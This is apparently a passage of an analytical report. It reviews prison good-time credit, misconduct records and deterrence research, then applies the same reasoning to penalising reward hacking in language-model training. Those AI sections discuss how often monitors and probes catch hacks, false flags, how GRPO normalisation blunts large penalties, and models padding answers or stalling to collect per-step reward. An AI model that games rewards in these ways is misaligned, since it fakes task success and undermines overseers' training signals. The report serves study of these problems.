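In the Dutch survey, differences between units accounted for 22 percent of the variation in whether prisoners had a report, but only 5 percent of the variation in whether they admitted misconduct. Bosma and colleagues take this as a sign that reports partly reflect how staff enforce the rules. Prisoners in minimum-security units, for instance, were much less likely to have a report than those in ordinary prison units, but no less likely to admit unreported misconduct.

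The share of violence that staff write up also differs between American states. According to the men whom Butler and colleagues interviewed, staff in Colorado knew of 13 percent of violent incidents between prisoners and wrote up 30 percent of those, or about 4 percent of all incidents. In Oregon, staff knew of 28 percent and wrote up 67 percent of those, or about 19 percent of all incidents. With only around 40 interviews per state, neither figure is precise. If the difference is real, though, a clean record is better evidence of peaceful conduct in Oregon than in Colorado. Oregon's prison department awards half of its earned time for a clean record.

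Race can also affect the gap. From 2015 to 2020, Black prisoners in New York were more than 22 percent likelier than white prisoners to be cited for misbehaviour, and Hispanic prisoners more than 12 percent likelier, according to a state inspector general's report described in the Associated Press' *Wide racial disparity in New York prison discipline* (2022). Like the English figures on added days, these rates don't separate conduct from enforcement. Poole and Regoli could separate the two in one prison because they had the men's own accounts. Black and white prisoners admitted similar amounts of rule-breaking, but Black prisoners received more write-ups.

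Earlier write-ups made the disparity worse. A prisoner's previous record predicted new write-ups much more strongly than the rule-breaking he admitted did, with standardised effects of 0.58 and 0.16. Guards may have watched men with a record more closely or taken their violations more seriously. For white prisoners a previous record had no clear effect of its own, while for black prisoners it was by far the best predictor. So a man who starts with a clean record may find it easier to keep one, even if he behaves no better than other prisoners.

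### Do the recorder's incentives change the record?

In Mississippi, private prisons had a financial interest in longer stays because they earned a daily fee for each occupied bed. A parole board of state employees decided most releases and took misconduct into account, so a private prison that wrote up more prisoners could expect to keep them longer. The state filled each new private prison within two weeks of its opening, so whether a prisoner went to one depended partly on when beds became available. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) uses that variation and estimates that a private prison added about 90 days to time served.

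Write-ups are the likely reason. In private prisons, 46 percent of prisoners received at least one, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. Private prisons held people with longer sentences, who have more time to receive write-ups, but even among prisoners with three-year sentences the figures were 37 percent in private prisons and 18 percent in public ones. After Mukherjee adjusted for offence, criminal history, security classification and other characteristics, the gap was 9 or 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

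This part of the study is weaker than the estimate of time served. The misconduct data begin in 2000, after most of the openings, so Mukherjee could not use the same natural experiment, and the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Profit is also only one possible explanation. Private prisons may have had harsher conditions that provoked more misconduct, or monitored prisoners better, or guards in public prisons may have under-reported. In *American capitalism and incarceration*, a 2021 interview with the American Economic Association, Mukherjee doubted that private prisons deliberately held on to people. She thought high staff turnover was the more likely cause, because inexperienced guards had not yet gained authority and so wrote more reports. Private guards earned about $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for public guards.

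The study is good evidence that the same conduct may produce different records under different management, but it doesn't establish that the daily fee was the cause or show which kind of record is more accurate. If private guards caught more real violations, a clean record from a private prison is the stronger evidence of compliance. If they wrote more unfounded reports, it is slightly weaker evidence, and people who had done nothing served some of the extra 90 days.

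Incentives can also discourage reporting. At Brook House, an immigration removal centre near Gatwick, the contractor G4S had to report its own failures and could lose money for them. A witness quoted in the Brook House Inquiry's *The Home Office contract performance management* accepted that, in purely financial terms, this gave the company a reason not to report. G4S was reporting its own failures rather than detainees' violations, but a guard who records an assault may also be recording a lapse in supervision. Incidents logged on paper can also be missing from central records. The Ministry of Justice's *Annex A* reports that when auditors compared paper logs from English and Welsh prison wings with the central incident system in 2017/18, they found assaults and self-harm under-reported in parts of the prison system.

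### When a clean record still ranks people

A defender of default credit could accept all this and reply that the record doesn't have to be complete. If frequent violators get caught more often than occasional ones, prisoners with clean records still tend to be better behaved than the rest.

There is evidence that prison misconduct records partly reflect actual conduct. In the Dutch survey, 55 percent of prisoners with a report admitted misconduct, against 18 percent of those without one. Steiner and Wooldredge found that most characteristics of prisoners and prisons had similar effects on recorded and self-reported misconduct, though the effects of a few, such as time served and prison size, differed. Daggett and Camp (2009), in *Do Official Misconduct Data Tell the Same Story*, found that how prisons ranked on official misconduct rates correlated with how they ranked on prisoners' feelings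 of safety. That supports using the records to compare prisons, which is easier than comparing individual prisoners because chance differences in who gets caught tend to average out over hundreds of people.

Ranking individuals by their records works when they face about the same chance of detection. Two prisoners on the same unit, under the same officers and with similar histories, may meet that condition, but prisoners in different places often don't. At the rates from the interviews, a man involved in twelve violent incidents in Colorado could expect about 0.5 write-ups, while a man involved in four in Oregon could expect about 0.75. Ranking them by write-ups would tend to make the more violent man look better behaved.

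Low detection also leaves most people with the same clean record. In the prison that Poole and Regoli studied, more than four in five men had no write-up for the month, so the record could not distinguish the few who had kept the rules from the many who had broken them repeatedly. A longer record would separate some of these men if each added month brought a real chance of detection, which it would not for a phone hidden where officers never search.

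Default credit depends on whether a record is clean rather than on who behaved better, so even an accurate ranking of conduct would do little to justify it.

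## When a possible deduction makes compliance the better choice

A scheme that credits people without checking them can still get them to comply if the risk of a deduction outweighs what they would gain by breaking a rule. Let C be the default credit for a period, g the gain from a violation, L the deduction and q the probability that a violation is detected. C, g and L are in days, so g is 5 if the prisoner would accept at most five extra days in prison to commit the violation. We assume that the prisoner weighs the possible deduction against the gain and cannot change q, although some agents can influence whether they are observed.

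Compliance pays C. A violation pays C + g, minus L if it is detected, which averages C + g − qL. Compliance is at least as good when C ≥ C + g − qL, or

q ≥ g / L

The size of the default credit doesn't affect the choice by itself, because the prisoner starts with the same credit whether he complies or not. Suppose a smuggled phone is worth 5 days to him and the deduction is 40 days. He does at least as well by complying if the probability of detection is at least 5/40, or 12.5 percent, whether he starts with 50 days of credit or 500. A larger credit changes the choice only if it allows a larger deduction, as in Oregon, where a prisoner loses half of the credit for the review period for a major violation.

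False flags make the condition harder to meet. If f is the chance that a compliant prisoner loses L anyway, compliance pays C − fL, and the condition becomes

(q − f)L ≥ g

With a false-flag rate of 2 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to 14.5 percent. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) derive the equivalent condition for fines in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, crediting Png (1986). Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence by lowering the expected fine for a violation, and wrongful convictions weaken it by raising the expected fine for compliance. If compliance is flagged as often as violations are (q = f), no deduction gives a reason to comply.

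### The argument for few checks and large deductions

Since only the product of probability and deduction matters, a large enough deduction can make up for very little monitoring. Without false flags, a 500-day deduction would deter the 5-day violation at a detection probability of 1 percent. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, applied this reasoning to policy. Catching and convicting offenders requires spending on police and courts. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment saves money without changing the number of offences. The cheapest policy is therefore to push the probability towards zero and raise the punishment to match. The argument is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since a rare, heavy loss deters them more than a frequent,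 light one with the same average.

The best defence of default credit under partial monitoring is that large deductions can make up for infrequent checks. A prison could search a few cells, deduct a lot of credit from anyone it caught, and credit everyone else without inspection. Added days cost the prison money, but if it caught half as many prisoners and added twice as many days to each sentence, the total number of added days would stay the same. The case looks even stronger in AI training, where increasing a deduction only means changing a number in the reward function, while every extra answer a monitor reads takes computing power.

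### When there is little left to take

Becker's policy requires deductions that can grow as the probability of detection falls. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and once it reaches that limit, only more detection can add deterrence. Good-time deductions are similarly limited to the credit the prisoner has left. With 10 days left, deterring the prisoner in the example takes a detection probability of 50 percent. With 4 days left, even certain detection would not be enough, because the phone is worth 5 days to the prisoner.

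Once the credit is gone, deductions can't deter further violations until new credit is granted. An Oregon prisoner with a major violation early in a review period has already lost the conduct half of the credit for that period, so a second violation brings no further loss unless the disciplinary order also takes back credit from earlier periods. Vesting has a similar effect, because older credit can no longer be deducted once it vests.

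The limit matters most when violations are rarely detected. The interviews and disciplinary records that Butler and colleagues collected suggest that prisons detect roughly 5 percent of violence between prisoners. The deduction then has to be 20 times the gain, so deterring a violation worth 5 days takes a deduction of 100 days. That is more than the 54 days of federal good time available for a full year, and more than the 84 days an English adjudicator can add for one incident. If 2 percent of compliant prisoners also lost days, the required deduction would rise to 167 days.

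Prisons also have other punishments. *Inmate Responses to Incentives for Good Behavior* (Hansen, Lee and Waddell, 2015) notes that Oregon uses privileges such as visits and better housing for prisoners whose crimes exclude them from sentence credit. Those privileges can add to L, but then less of any deterrence is due to the default credit.

### Small violations and serious ones

Taking all the remaining credit for a small violation also removes the credit incentive to avoid a worse one. Suppose an officer finds a phone on a prisoner who has 40 days of credit left, and the penalty for either having a phone or assaulting an officer is the loss of all 40 days. The prisoner would lose no additional credit by attacking the officer to get rid of the phone. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether also to kill the victim. Economists call the incentive to choose the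 lesser harm marginal deterrence.

If two violations have gains g₁ and g₂, deductions L₁ and L₂, and the same detection probability, a person who is going to commit one of them chooses the lesser only when

q(L₂ − L₁) ≥ g₂ − g₁

If a minor and a serious violation both carry the maximum deduction, the difference between their deductions is zero, so the more rewarding violation is the better choice for someone who will commit one of them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the best policy sets the penalty for the lesser act below the level that would otherwise be right for it, accepting more small violations in order to have fewer serious ones.

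Looking harder for serious violations would give an authority more freedom in setting deductions, but an officer on patrol sees whatever is going on, and so does a monitor that reads whole answers. When one detection probability covers every kind of violation, Polinsky and Shavell find that it has to be high enough for the worst acts, and that only those acts should carry the maximum penalty. Becker's policy of combining a very low detection probability with very high punishment is then wrong for most rules.

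### Certainty and severity

The inequality treats a doubling of q and a doubling of L as equivalent. Becker knew that experienced judges thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. In his model, that belief implies that offenders like risk. If they do, lowering the probability of punishment and raising its severity in proportion leads to more crime.

Later evidence mostly supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews five studies of punishment that he finds convincing. In Florida, the penalties for most crimes rise sharply at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts, but offending barely fell at that age. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent gun offenders to federal court for longer sentences had no apparent effect on gun homicide. But under California's three-strikes law, people with two qualifying convictions, who faced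 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one. A short spell in jail also worked well in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, where people who didn't pay were almost certain to be jailed soon.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) reviews about three dozen studies, reanalyses eight of them, and also concludes that tougher sentences hardly deter crime.

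Diminishing returns would make Becker's exchange much less favourable. Suppose a 160-day deduction matters only twice as much to a prisoner as a 40-day one. Quadrupling the deduction then lets the prison cut the detection probability from 12.5 percent to 6.25 percent, rather than to the 3.1 percent or so implied by the inequality. But most of this evidence concerns sentences of years, while good-time deductions often run to weeks or months. Nagin interprets the fines trial as showing that changes in short punishments do matter, so a prison that takes three days for a fight may still gain some deterrence by taking ten.

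Nagin argues that the certainty of getting caught deters people partly because an arrest has its own consequences, such as family disapproval and the loss of a job, however light the sentence. These consequences depend on getting caught and do not grow with the deduction.

Some people also comply without calculating whether compliance is the better choice. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. Many employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but a substantial proportion did not, and the difference was related to how they felt the employer treated them. A default credit scheme can safely leave people who comply regardless of monitoring unchecked, though a clean record doesn't identify them.

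### What large deductions cost people who comply

Suppose 1,000 prisoners comply for a month and the false-flag rate is 2 percent. With a 40-day deduction, 20 of them lose 40 days each. If the prison checks a quarter as often and raises the deduction to 160 days, five of them lose 160 days each. The total loss is 800 days either way and the incentive to comply is the same, but fewer people bear the loss and each loses four times as much. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is a reason for lower penalties if people dislike risk. It can be a strong reason, because those who comply often far outnumber those who do not.

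But a low detection probability isn't always worse for compliant people. For each of the three thresholds that Wong and colleagues tested for one of their probes, the table gives the smallest deduction that would make hacking unprofitable and the average amount it would take from an honest answer. The figures apply if the probe reads every answer.

| Threshold | q − f | Smallest sufficient deduction | Average loss per honest answer |
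|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 12.2 points | 8.2 × g | 0.07 × g |
| Middle | 41.4 points | 2.4 × g | 0.23 × g |
| Loosest | about 48 points | about 2.1 × g | about 0.8 × g |

The strictest threshold catches the fewest hacks but takes the least from honest answers, even though its deduction is four times as large as the loosest threshold's. For each percentage point of honest answers flagged, the strictest threshold catches about 16 percentage points of hacks, while the loosest catches about two. So Becker's advice works well for this probe if the developer can impose a deduction of more than eight times the gain.

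### The same condition in training

For a language model in training, the inequality becomes a condition on average rewards, because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored above average, whether or not the model weighs its options. In the earlier example of sixteen answers, a hack earned 3.5 before any deduction and an honest attempt 2.0 on average, so g was 1.5, while q − f was 1/4 − 1/12, or 1/6. A deduction of 3.0 therefore lowered the average reward for hacks by only 0.5 more than it did for honest answers, and hacks still scored higher on average. A deduction of 9.0 would have made the two averages equal.

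Research on noisy graders can make this problem look easier than it is. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO training with a grader that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. In this report's notation, they found that if q is greater than f, wrong answers die out and grading errors only slow the learning. If q is less than f, wrong answers take over, and if the two are equal, there is no systematic change. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors.

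*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for grading errors. The peak test score was 0.89 when the grader failed 5 percent of right answers and passed 5 percent of wrong ones, 0.87 when both rates were 30 percent, and 0.78 at 50 percent. These figures come from very few runs. In both projects, though, a wrong answer could earn credit only through a grading error, so g was zero. When a hack earns more than the honest attempt it replaces, q − f has to exceed g/L for compliance to be the better choice, and a grader that is merely better than chance may not be good enough.

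The default credit cancels here too, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a problem raises the group's average by the same amount and leaves each answer's advantage unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, proves that shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its normalised advantage. It also shows that when ordinary GRPO adds two rewards together, changing their relative scale can reverse which answer gets the higher advantage, so the size of the deduction relative to the task reward still matters.

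But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of harsher penalties. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, shows that when one answer in a group of N is penalised and the others all have equal rewards, the penalised answer gets an advantage of −√(N−1), whatever the size of the penalty. In such groups, setting larger deductions for more serious violations therefore provides no marginal deterrence.

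The same property can make Becker's exchange fail completely. Suppose fifteen honest answers to a hard problem fail and earn 0.5 each, while one hack earns 3.5 unless the monitor flags it. An undetected hack gets an advantage of √15, or about +3.9. A detected hack gets about −3.9 for any deduction above 3.0. With such a deduction, the hack's average advantage is negative only if the monitor catches it more than half the time. For a deduction of 300, the inequality would have put that threshold at 1 percent.

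An enormous deduction also reduces what the model learns from the other answers in the group. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one reward in a group becomes extreme, the differences between the advantages of all the others approach zero. For instance, suppose a group has eight correct answers at 3.5, seven failures at 0.5 and one detected hack. If the deduction leaves the hack with 0.5, a correct answer's advantage is 2 higher than a failure's. If the deduction is 100, the gap falls to about 0.13, and the model learns very little from that group about solving the problem.

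Some variants avoid the limit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average but skips the division. The constant still cancels, but a deduction of 300 counts a hundred times as much as one of 3, so the threshold is g/L again. However, a single false flag can then push very hard against an honest answer.

### Credit for every step

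The default credit no longer cancels out if the model can affect how much of it there is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change which policies are best if every course of action from a given situation takes the same number of steps, but can change them if some end sooner. For example, if an agent gets a negative reward for each step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is to go there quickly. If the added constant makes that reward positive, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

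Suppose an AI agent earns 0.1 for each step not flagged as a violation and 1 for finishing the task. If it is never flagged, it earns 2 by finishing in ten steps, but 10 by continuing for a hundred steps without finishing. Stalling need not break any rule, so better monitoring would not help. Prisoners have no such incentive to stall, because their credit shortens their stay.

Experiments have produced both this problem and its opposite. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to copy demonstrations in simulated environments. When every step earned a positive reward, the agents never learned the task, and every episode ran to the time limit. When every step earned a negative reward, they did better where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. Where the episode could end in other ways, they tended to end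 it sooner but succeed less often.

Language models can similarly pad or compress their answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for its critiques learned to repeat identical ones. Its responses grew very long, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. In *Stop Summation* (2025), by contrast, subtracting an average reward at each step penalised answers with more steps, and the model came to write everything as one enormous step. A single default credit for each finished task avoids these incentives, since the model can't collect it twice.

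### Does it matter whether the credit comes first?

The inequality treats losing 40 days already credited the same as failing to earn 40 days later, but people may not. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, suggests that credit given in advance should deter violations more than credit earned later. According to Hansen and colleagues, Oregon's scheme uses this framing by having staff tell new prisoners to expect the full reduction.

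Employers have tried this by paying bonuses in advance and taking them back if workers miss a target. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports a test with 294 car dealerships and $66 million in bonuses. A manufacturer paid some dealers before the month's sales and others afterwards, with the same targets and amounts. Over four months, the prepaid dealers each sold about 2.3 fewer cars a month than the comparison predicted. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.086), but it gives no sign of the expected improvement.

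The dealers had separate targets for two groups of models. Dealers with prepaid bonuses became less likely to finish just short of the target that carried the larger bonus, but their sales of the other group of models fell. Pierce and colleagues' explanation is that loss framing motivates people to avoid the loss, so it reliably helps only when performing better is the only way to do that. They also cite a meta-analysis in which loss framing had large positive effects in laboratory experiments but almost none on average in the field. Publication bias and small samples partly explain the difference.

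A prisoner can protect credit by keeping the rules or by hiding violations better, and loss framing could encourage either. *Loss-Framed Incentives and Employee (Mis-)Behavior* reports a laboratory experiment in which presenting pay as something to lose increased theft but did not significantly improve task performance. Prisoners may react differently from laboratory participants, and time in prison is a much bigger stake than a small payment. Still, this evidence offers little reason to think that giving credit first would make a weakly monitored scheme a stronger deterrent.

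This kind of framing makes no difference in AI training. An answer that starts with 3.5 and loses 3.0 gets the same final reward as one that starts with 0.5 and gains nothing, so the algorithm makes the same update.

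## Whether sentence credits reduce misconduct in prison

Three questions need separate answers: whether having credit at stake reduces misconduct, whether a larger stake reduces it further, and whether losing credit improves a prisoner's later conduct. For example, a prisoner with 100 days of credit might behave well for fear of losing them, behave no better with 150 days, and behave worse after losing 30.

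Prisoners lose little credit for the average violation, which gives some reason to expect small effects on misconduct. Steiner and Cain (2017), in *The Effect of Removing Sentencing Credits on Inmate Misbehavior*, followed 1,410 people who entered Nebraska's prisons in 2009 and broke at least one rule. By July 2014 they had 13,595 guilty findings, and officials took away good-time credit for only 6 percent of these. The most common deduction was 30 days and the average was about 42, so the average loss per guilty finding was about 2.5 days. If only one violation in five led to a guilty finding, the average loss per violation would be half a day. Violent and other serious offences were far more likely to lead to deductions than minor ones, so the expected loss for an assault was higher.

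### Taking away credit or parole

The most direct test is to remove the credit and see whether misconduct rises. Michigan removed good-time credit for some prisoners, who then had to serve their whole minimum sentence. Emshoff and Davidson (1987), as summarised in Steiner and Cain's *Examining the Effects of Nebraska's Good Time Laws* (2014), compared prisoners sentenced before and after the change. Misconduct rates and participation in riots did not change significantly, and the prisoners without good time were involved in fewer critical incidents. But the two groups entered prison at different times, so some other change in Michigan's prisons could have offset a rise in misconduct caused by removing the credit.

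A comparison in Iowa also found little difference in misconduct. People convicted of serious robbery there had to serve 70 percent of a mandatory sentence before they could earn any credit. Johnson and Stageberg compared them with people charged with the same crimes but convicted of lesser ones, who could earn 1.2 days of credit for each day served from the start. The two groups had very similar misconduct rates over their first three years. However, people who avoid the more serious conviction may differ from those who don't in ways that affect misconduct.

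By contrast, evidence from Florida suggests that sentence credits reduce misconduct. Bales and Miller found more violent, property and disorderly infractions among prisoners who had to serve 85 percent of their sentences with no chance of good time. But Florida had changed its whole sentencing system, so the groups differed in more than their access to good time.

Published accounts of a similar study in North Carolina give opposite results. According to the abstract of *Comparing Disciplinary Infraction Rates of North Carolina Fair Sentencing and Structured Sentencing* (Memory, Guo and colleagues, 1999), prisoners who could still lose time off generally had more disciplinary convictions. The abstract presents this as what the researchers expected from deterrence theory, but that theory would predict fewer convictions. Steiner and Cain report that prisoners who had less to lose had more infractions.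 The abstract probably contains an error, but the conflict makes it hard to give the study much weight.

Stronger evidence comes from Georgia, where prisoners lost the chance of parole rather than good time. From 1998, the state required people convicted of certain offences, mostly robbery and assault, to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences. Kuziemko's *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* compared how behaviour changed among these prisoners and among those convicted of other crimes, using records for about 40,000 people sentenced between 1993 and 2001. Most of those affected had already been serving nearly 90 percent, so their time in prison rose by only about two months relative to the others. But they lost the hope of leaving much earlier than average. Before the reform, a quarter of them had left after serving about three quarters of their sentences or less, and a tenth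 after about half or less.

With everyone included, infractions rose relative to the comparison group by a statistically insignificant 0.05 per prisoner per year, from an average of 0.94. Leaving out the 2 percent of prisoners with the highest infraction rates gave a significant rise of 0.10, or about 13 percent of the average. Two points support this second result, although dropping data can produce a spurious one. An analysis of the median prisoner, which a few extreme cases can't distort, also showed a rise. Kuziemko also argues that prisoners with very many infractions had little hope of early parole under either system, so the reform took little from them. The main remaining doubt is the comparison group, whose crimes were generally less serious and whose prison terms were much shorter.

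Arizona's reform produced a larger estimate. Macdonald's thesis, *Essays in the economics of crime*, compares prisoners on either side of the sharp cutoff that the state created when it ended discretionary release. Judges gave the later group 20 percent shorter sentences, so the two groups served about the same time and differed mainly in whether good behaviour could get them out sooner. Infractions were 50 percent higher in the group without that chance. *Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism* (Macdonald, 2024) puts the increase at 22 to 55 percent and also finds a 24 percent fall in education enrolment. The main risk in this design is that something else about the prisoners or their treatment changed at the cutoff.

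Unlike default credit, parole requires a board to consider a prisoner's case before agreeing to early release, and a prisoner who merely avoids write-ups may not persuade the board. The Georgia and Arizona results show that prisoners respond to the prospect of early release, but they do not show that prisoners respond the same way when release is automatic.

Indiana allows a rough comparison of old and new credit rules. Under its 1977 penal code, prisoners received credit as long as they did not misbehave, and most were released on their presumed parole date. *Good Time and Prisoner Misconduct* (Schafer, 1982) examined violations at the Indiana Reformatory, a maximum-security men's prison, as the share of prisoners under the new rules rose from about 15 percent to over 90 percent between July 1978 and April 1980. Minor violations clearly increased, while major ones showed no pattern. The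 study covered a single prison with no comparison group, and Schafer could not tell whether prisoners had broken more minor rules or officers had enforced them more strictly.

### Raising the credit from 20 to 30 percent

Oregon changed the maximum reduction several times between 2009 and 2013, mainly to save money. The maximum depended on the crime and its date, so two people who committed the same offence a few weeks apart could have different maximums. In a preliminary 2015 draft, Hansen and colleagues used records on 7,369 men to compare those whose crimes fell just before a change with those whose crimes fell just after. The extra ten percentage points in the maximum amounted to roughly 80 days on the average sentence in the affected groups.

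The study found no significant difference in major misconduct at any of the three changes it examined. In the largest comparison, covering 3,447 men, those due to get the higher maximum had 0.27 fewer major violations each, against an average of 1.79. In the other two, the men with the higher maximum had slightly more violations.

These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The 95 percent confidence interval in the largest comparison runs from about 1.0 fewer violations to 0.5 more, so the true effect could be a fall of more than half or a rise of a quarter. Many men due to get the higher maximum also didn't get it, which would dilute any effect. The share who had it rose by only about 40 percentage points at that cutoff.

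The six-month reviews allowed a more precise test. A prisoner with a clean record on the day before a review needs only one more day of good behavior to secure the credit for that period, but after the review needs another six months of it to secure the next credit. If prisoners respond to this difference, misconduct should fall as a review approaches and jump once it has passed.

Hansen and colleagues found neither in 1.9 million prisoner-days of data. Prisoners committed a major violation on about 0.4 percent of days, and the estimated change after a review was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 14 percent of that rate. Misconduct dipped on the days just before and just after a review. The dip before a review fits deterrence among prisoners who think only a day ahead, but the dip afterward doesn't, and it also appeared among prisoners whose crimes made them ineligible for credit.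 In the draft's conclusion, Hansen and colleagues write that behaviour was significantly worse right after a review, which contradicts their abstract and their estimates.

Oregon goes by the date of the ruling, which may make this test less informative if the state already did so then. A fight the day before a review would usually have reduced credit for the next period, just like a fight the day after, so there would be no reason to expect a jump on the review date. Behavior should still have improved gradually before each review, but it did not.

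Washington State provides some indirect evidence on larger credits. It raised the maximum sentence reduction for eligible non-violent offenders from 33 to 50 percent. According to Steiner and Cain's summary, Drake, Barnoski and Aos found a 3.5 percent lower rate of new felonies among people sentenced after the change than among a matched group sentenced before it, and no difference in violent felonies. The study did not measure behaviour in prison, and the later group tended to spend less time there, which could itself have affected reoffending.

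### After a prisoner loses days

Losing days of credit could teach a prisoner that violations have consequences. It could also anger him, cut him off from programmes, put him among other prisoners whom staff regard as troublemakers, or bring him under closer watch. Steiner and Cain tested for an overall effect in Nebraska in two ways and got conflicting results.

One analysis of 161,248 prisoner-weeks compared each prisoner's weeks before and after losing good time. Prisoners had a recorded violation in about 8 percent of all weeks. After a loss, the weekly probability of a violation was roughly one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. Violent misconduct fell proportionally much more, with the odds down by more than half after a first loss, but it was rare to begin with.

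The size of the deduction made little difference. Among the 267 prisoners who lost any days, misconduct fell by about five percentage points whether the deduction was 15 days or 90. It fell by about ten points after deductions of at least 180 days, but these were only 1 percent of all deductions, and violence fell no more after them than after smaller ones.

The other analysis compared prisoners with each other. In their first year, 183 prisoners lost good time after a guilty finding, while 1,106 received only other punishments. Those who lost good time were on average seven years younger, were three times as likely to report belonging to a gang, and had worse disciplinary histories. To account for these differences, Steiner and Cain used such characteristics to estimate each prisoner's probability of losing good time, called a propensity score. They then paired each of the 183 with the prisoner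 from the other group whose score was closest. The matched groups had similar averages on every measured characteristic.

The 2014 report compared the same 183 prisoners with a different matched group. The table gives the share of each group with a recorded violation after the first year.

| Later misconduct | Lost good time | Matched group, 2014 | Matched group, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any** | 73% | 74% | 63% |
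| **Violent** | 34% | 25% | 21% |
| **Class I (most serious)** | 40% | 34% | 26% |

Prisoners who lost days were 10 percentage points more likely than the 2017 group to commit any misconduct, 14 points more likely to commit violence and 15 points more likely to commit a Class I offence. The last two figures come from Steiner and Cain's (2019) correction to the article and differ slightly from the table because of rounding. In the comparison with the 2014 group, only the difference in violence was significant. The estimate for misconduct in general is fragile, because the effect disappeared when a different set of similar prisoners was used.

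Some of the difference arises because people who lose good time stay in prison longer and so have more time to break rules. When Steiner and Cain adjusted for this, the gap in overall misconduct was no longer significant, and the gaps in violent and Class I offences shrank but remained. Monthly rates of misconduct did not differ significantly. Matching also can't account for anything missing from the files. If officials took days from prisoners whose offences or attitudes seemed more threatening than the record showed, those prisoners might have committed more violence anyway. A hidden factor would have to raise the odds of both losing days and later violence by more than 260 percent to explain away the result for violence, but about 30 percent would be enough for misconduct in general.

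Steiner and Cain trust the week-by-week analysis more because it compares prisoners with themselves and covers their whole time in prison. But it is also biased, because officials take away good time after a violation, often a serious one. The weeks before a loss therefore always include at least one with a violation, and the weeks afterwards would tend to look better even if the deduction had no effect. In over 90 percent of cases, officials also put the prisoner in segregation or confined him to a cell, which limits the opportunity to misbehave for a while. So the lost credit may not have caused the small improvement. Steiner and Cain conclude that taking good time has little or no deterrent effect on the prisoners who lose it.

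Of 3,061 people who left Nebraska's prisons in 2011, 470 had lost good time. Within two years, 31 percent of those 470 were back in prison, compared with 26 percent of a matched group. Adjusting for remaining differences in disciplinary history widened the gap to 7 percentage points.

The difference came entirely from people who had got some or all of their days back. Of these 295 people, 37 percent returned to prison, compared with 23 percent of their matched group. The 175 who got nothing back did no worse than their own matched group. Nebraska restores days only after a prisoner has gone a year without a Class I offence and six months without any other major one. The groups still differed in their earlier violations, so the comparison doesn't show that restoring days did harm. But having a recent record clean enough to get days back did not predict that someone would stay out of prison.

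### Better conduct, better hiding or fewer reports

Nearly all these studies count official reports of misconduct, which miss many violations. A fall in reports could mean that prisoners broke fewer rules or hid violations better, or that officers recorded fewer of the violations they saw. Reports could also rise without any increase in violations, because prisoners with no early release to lose have less reason to hide what they do. If prisons had been recording one violation in ten, recording one in eight would raise the reported infraction rate by 25 percent, which is within Macdonald's range for Arizona.

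Officers may also change how often they write reports once a report can no longer delay release. Some may write fewer because a report achieves less, while others may write more because they can no longer get cooperation by threatening to write one. The Georgia and Arizona designs reduce this problem because they compare affected and unaffected prisoners in the same state system over similar periods, so a general change in enforcement would affect both groups. However, officers could still treat the two groups differently.

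The reoffending results from these two states do not depend on prison reports. In Georgia, the reform raised the share of people who returned to prison within three years by 6.5 percentage points, against an average of about 22 percent. In Arizona, reoffending rose by 4.8 points. These increases are good reason to think that losing the chance of early release changed how prisoners behaved, not only what officers recorded. But they concern conduct after release, so they can't show how much of the rise in prison infractions was real.

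Oregon's flat results are also fairly robust to this problem. Better behaviour and better concealment would both reduce reports, so if reports did not fall as a review approached, prisoners probably neither behaved better nor hid more. An improvement in behaviour could have been hidden only if officers reported a larger share of violations as the review approached.

The findings on violence in Nebraska are more open to doubt. Steiner and Cain note that officials may watch prisoners more closely after they lose days. Serious violence is harder to overlook than a minor infraction, but prisons still miss much of it, so closer supervision could explain some of the gap in recorded violence.

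These studies of credits rely on the same kind of record that prisons use to decide whether prisoners keep their credit. To tell whether prisoners are following the rules or hiding violations, researchers would need to ask prisoners under different credit rules about their conduct. Bosma and colleagues asked prisoners in Dutch prisons about their conduct but did not compare credit rules.

### Why prison staff want to keep credits

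Many people who run prisons would see little practical importance in these doubts. Hansen and colleagues cite a 1986 review in which prison officials generally considered good time important for keeping control. When Georgia announced its reform, the president of the correctional officers' union asked "what carrot or stick is there for inmates" who could no longer hope for parole. The state's prisons had already removed weights and televisions, so officers had few other privileges to offer or withhold.

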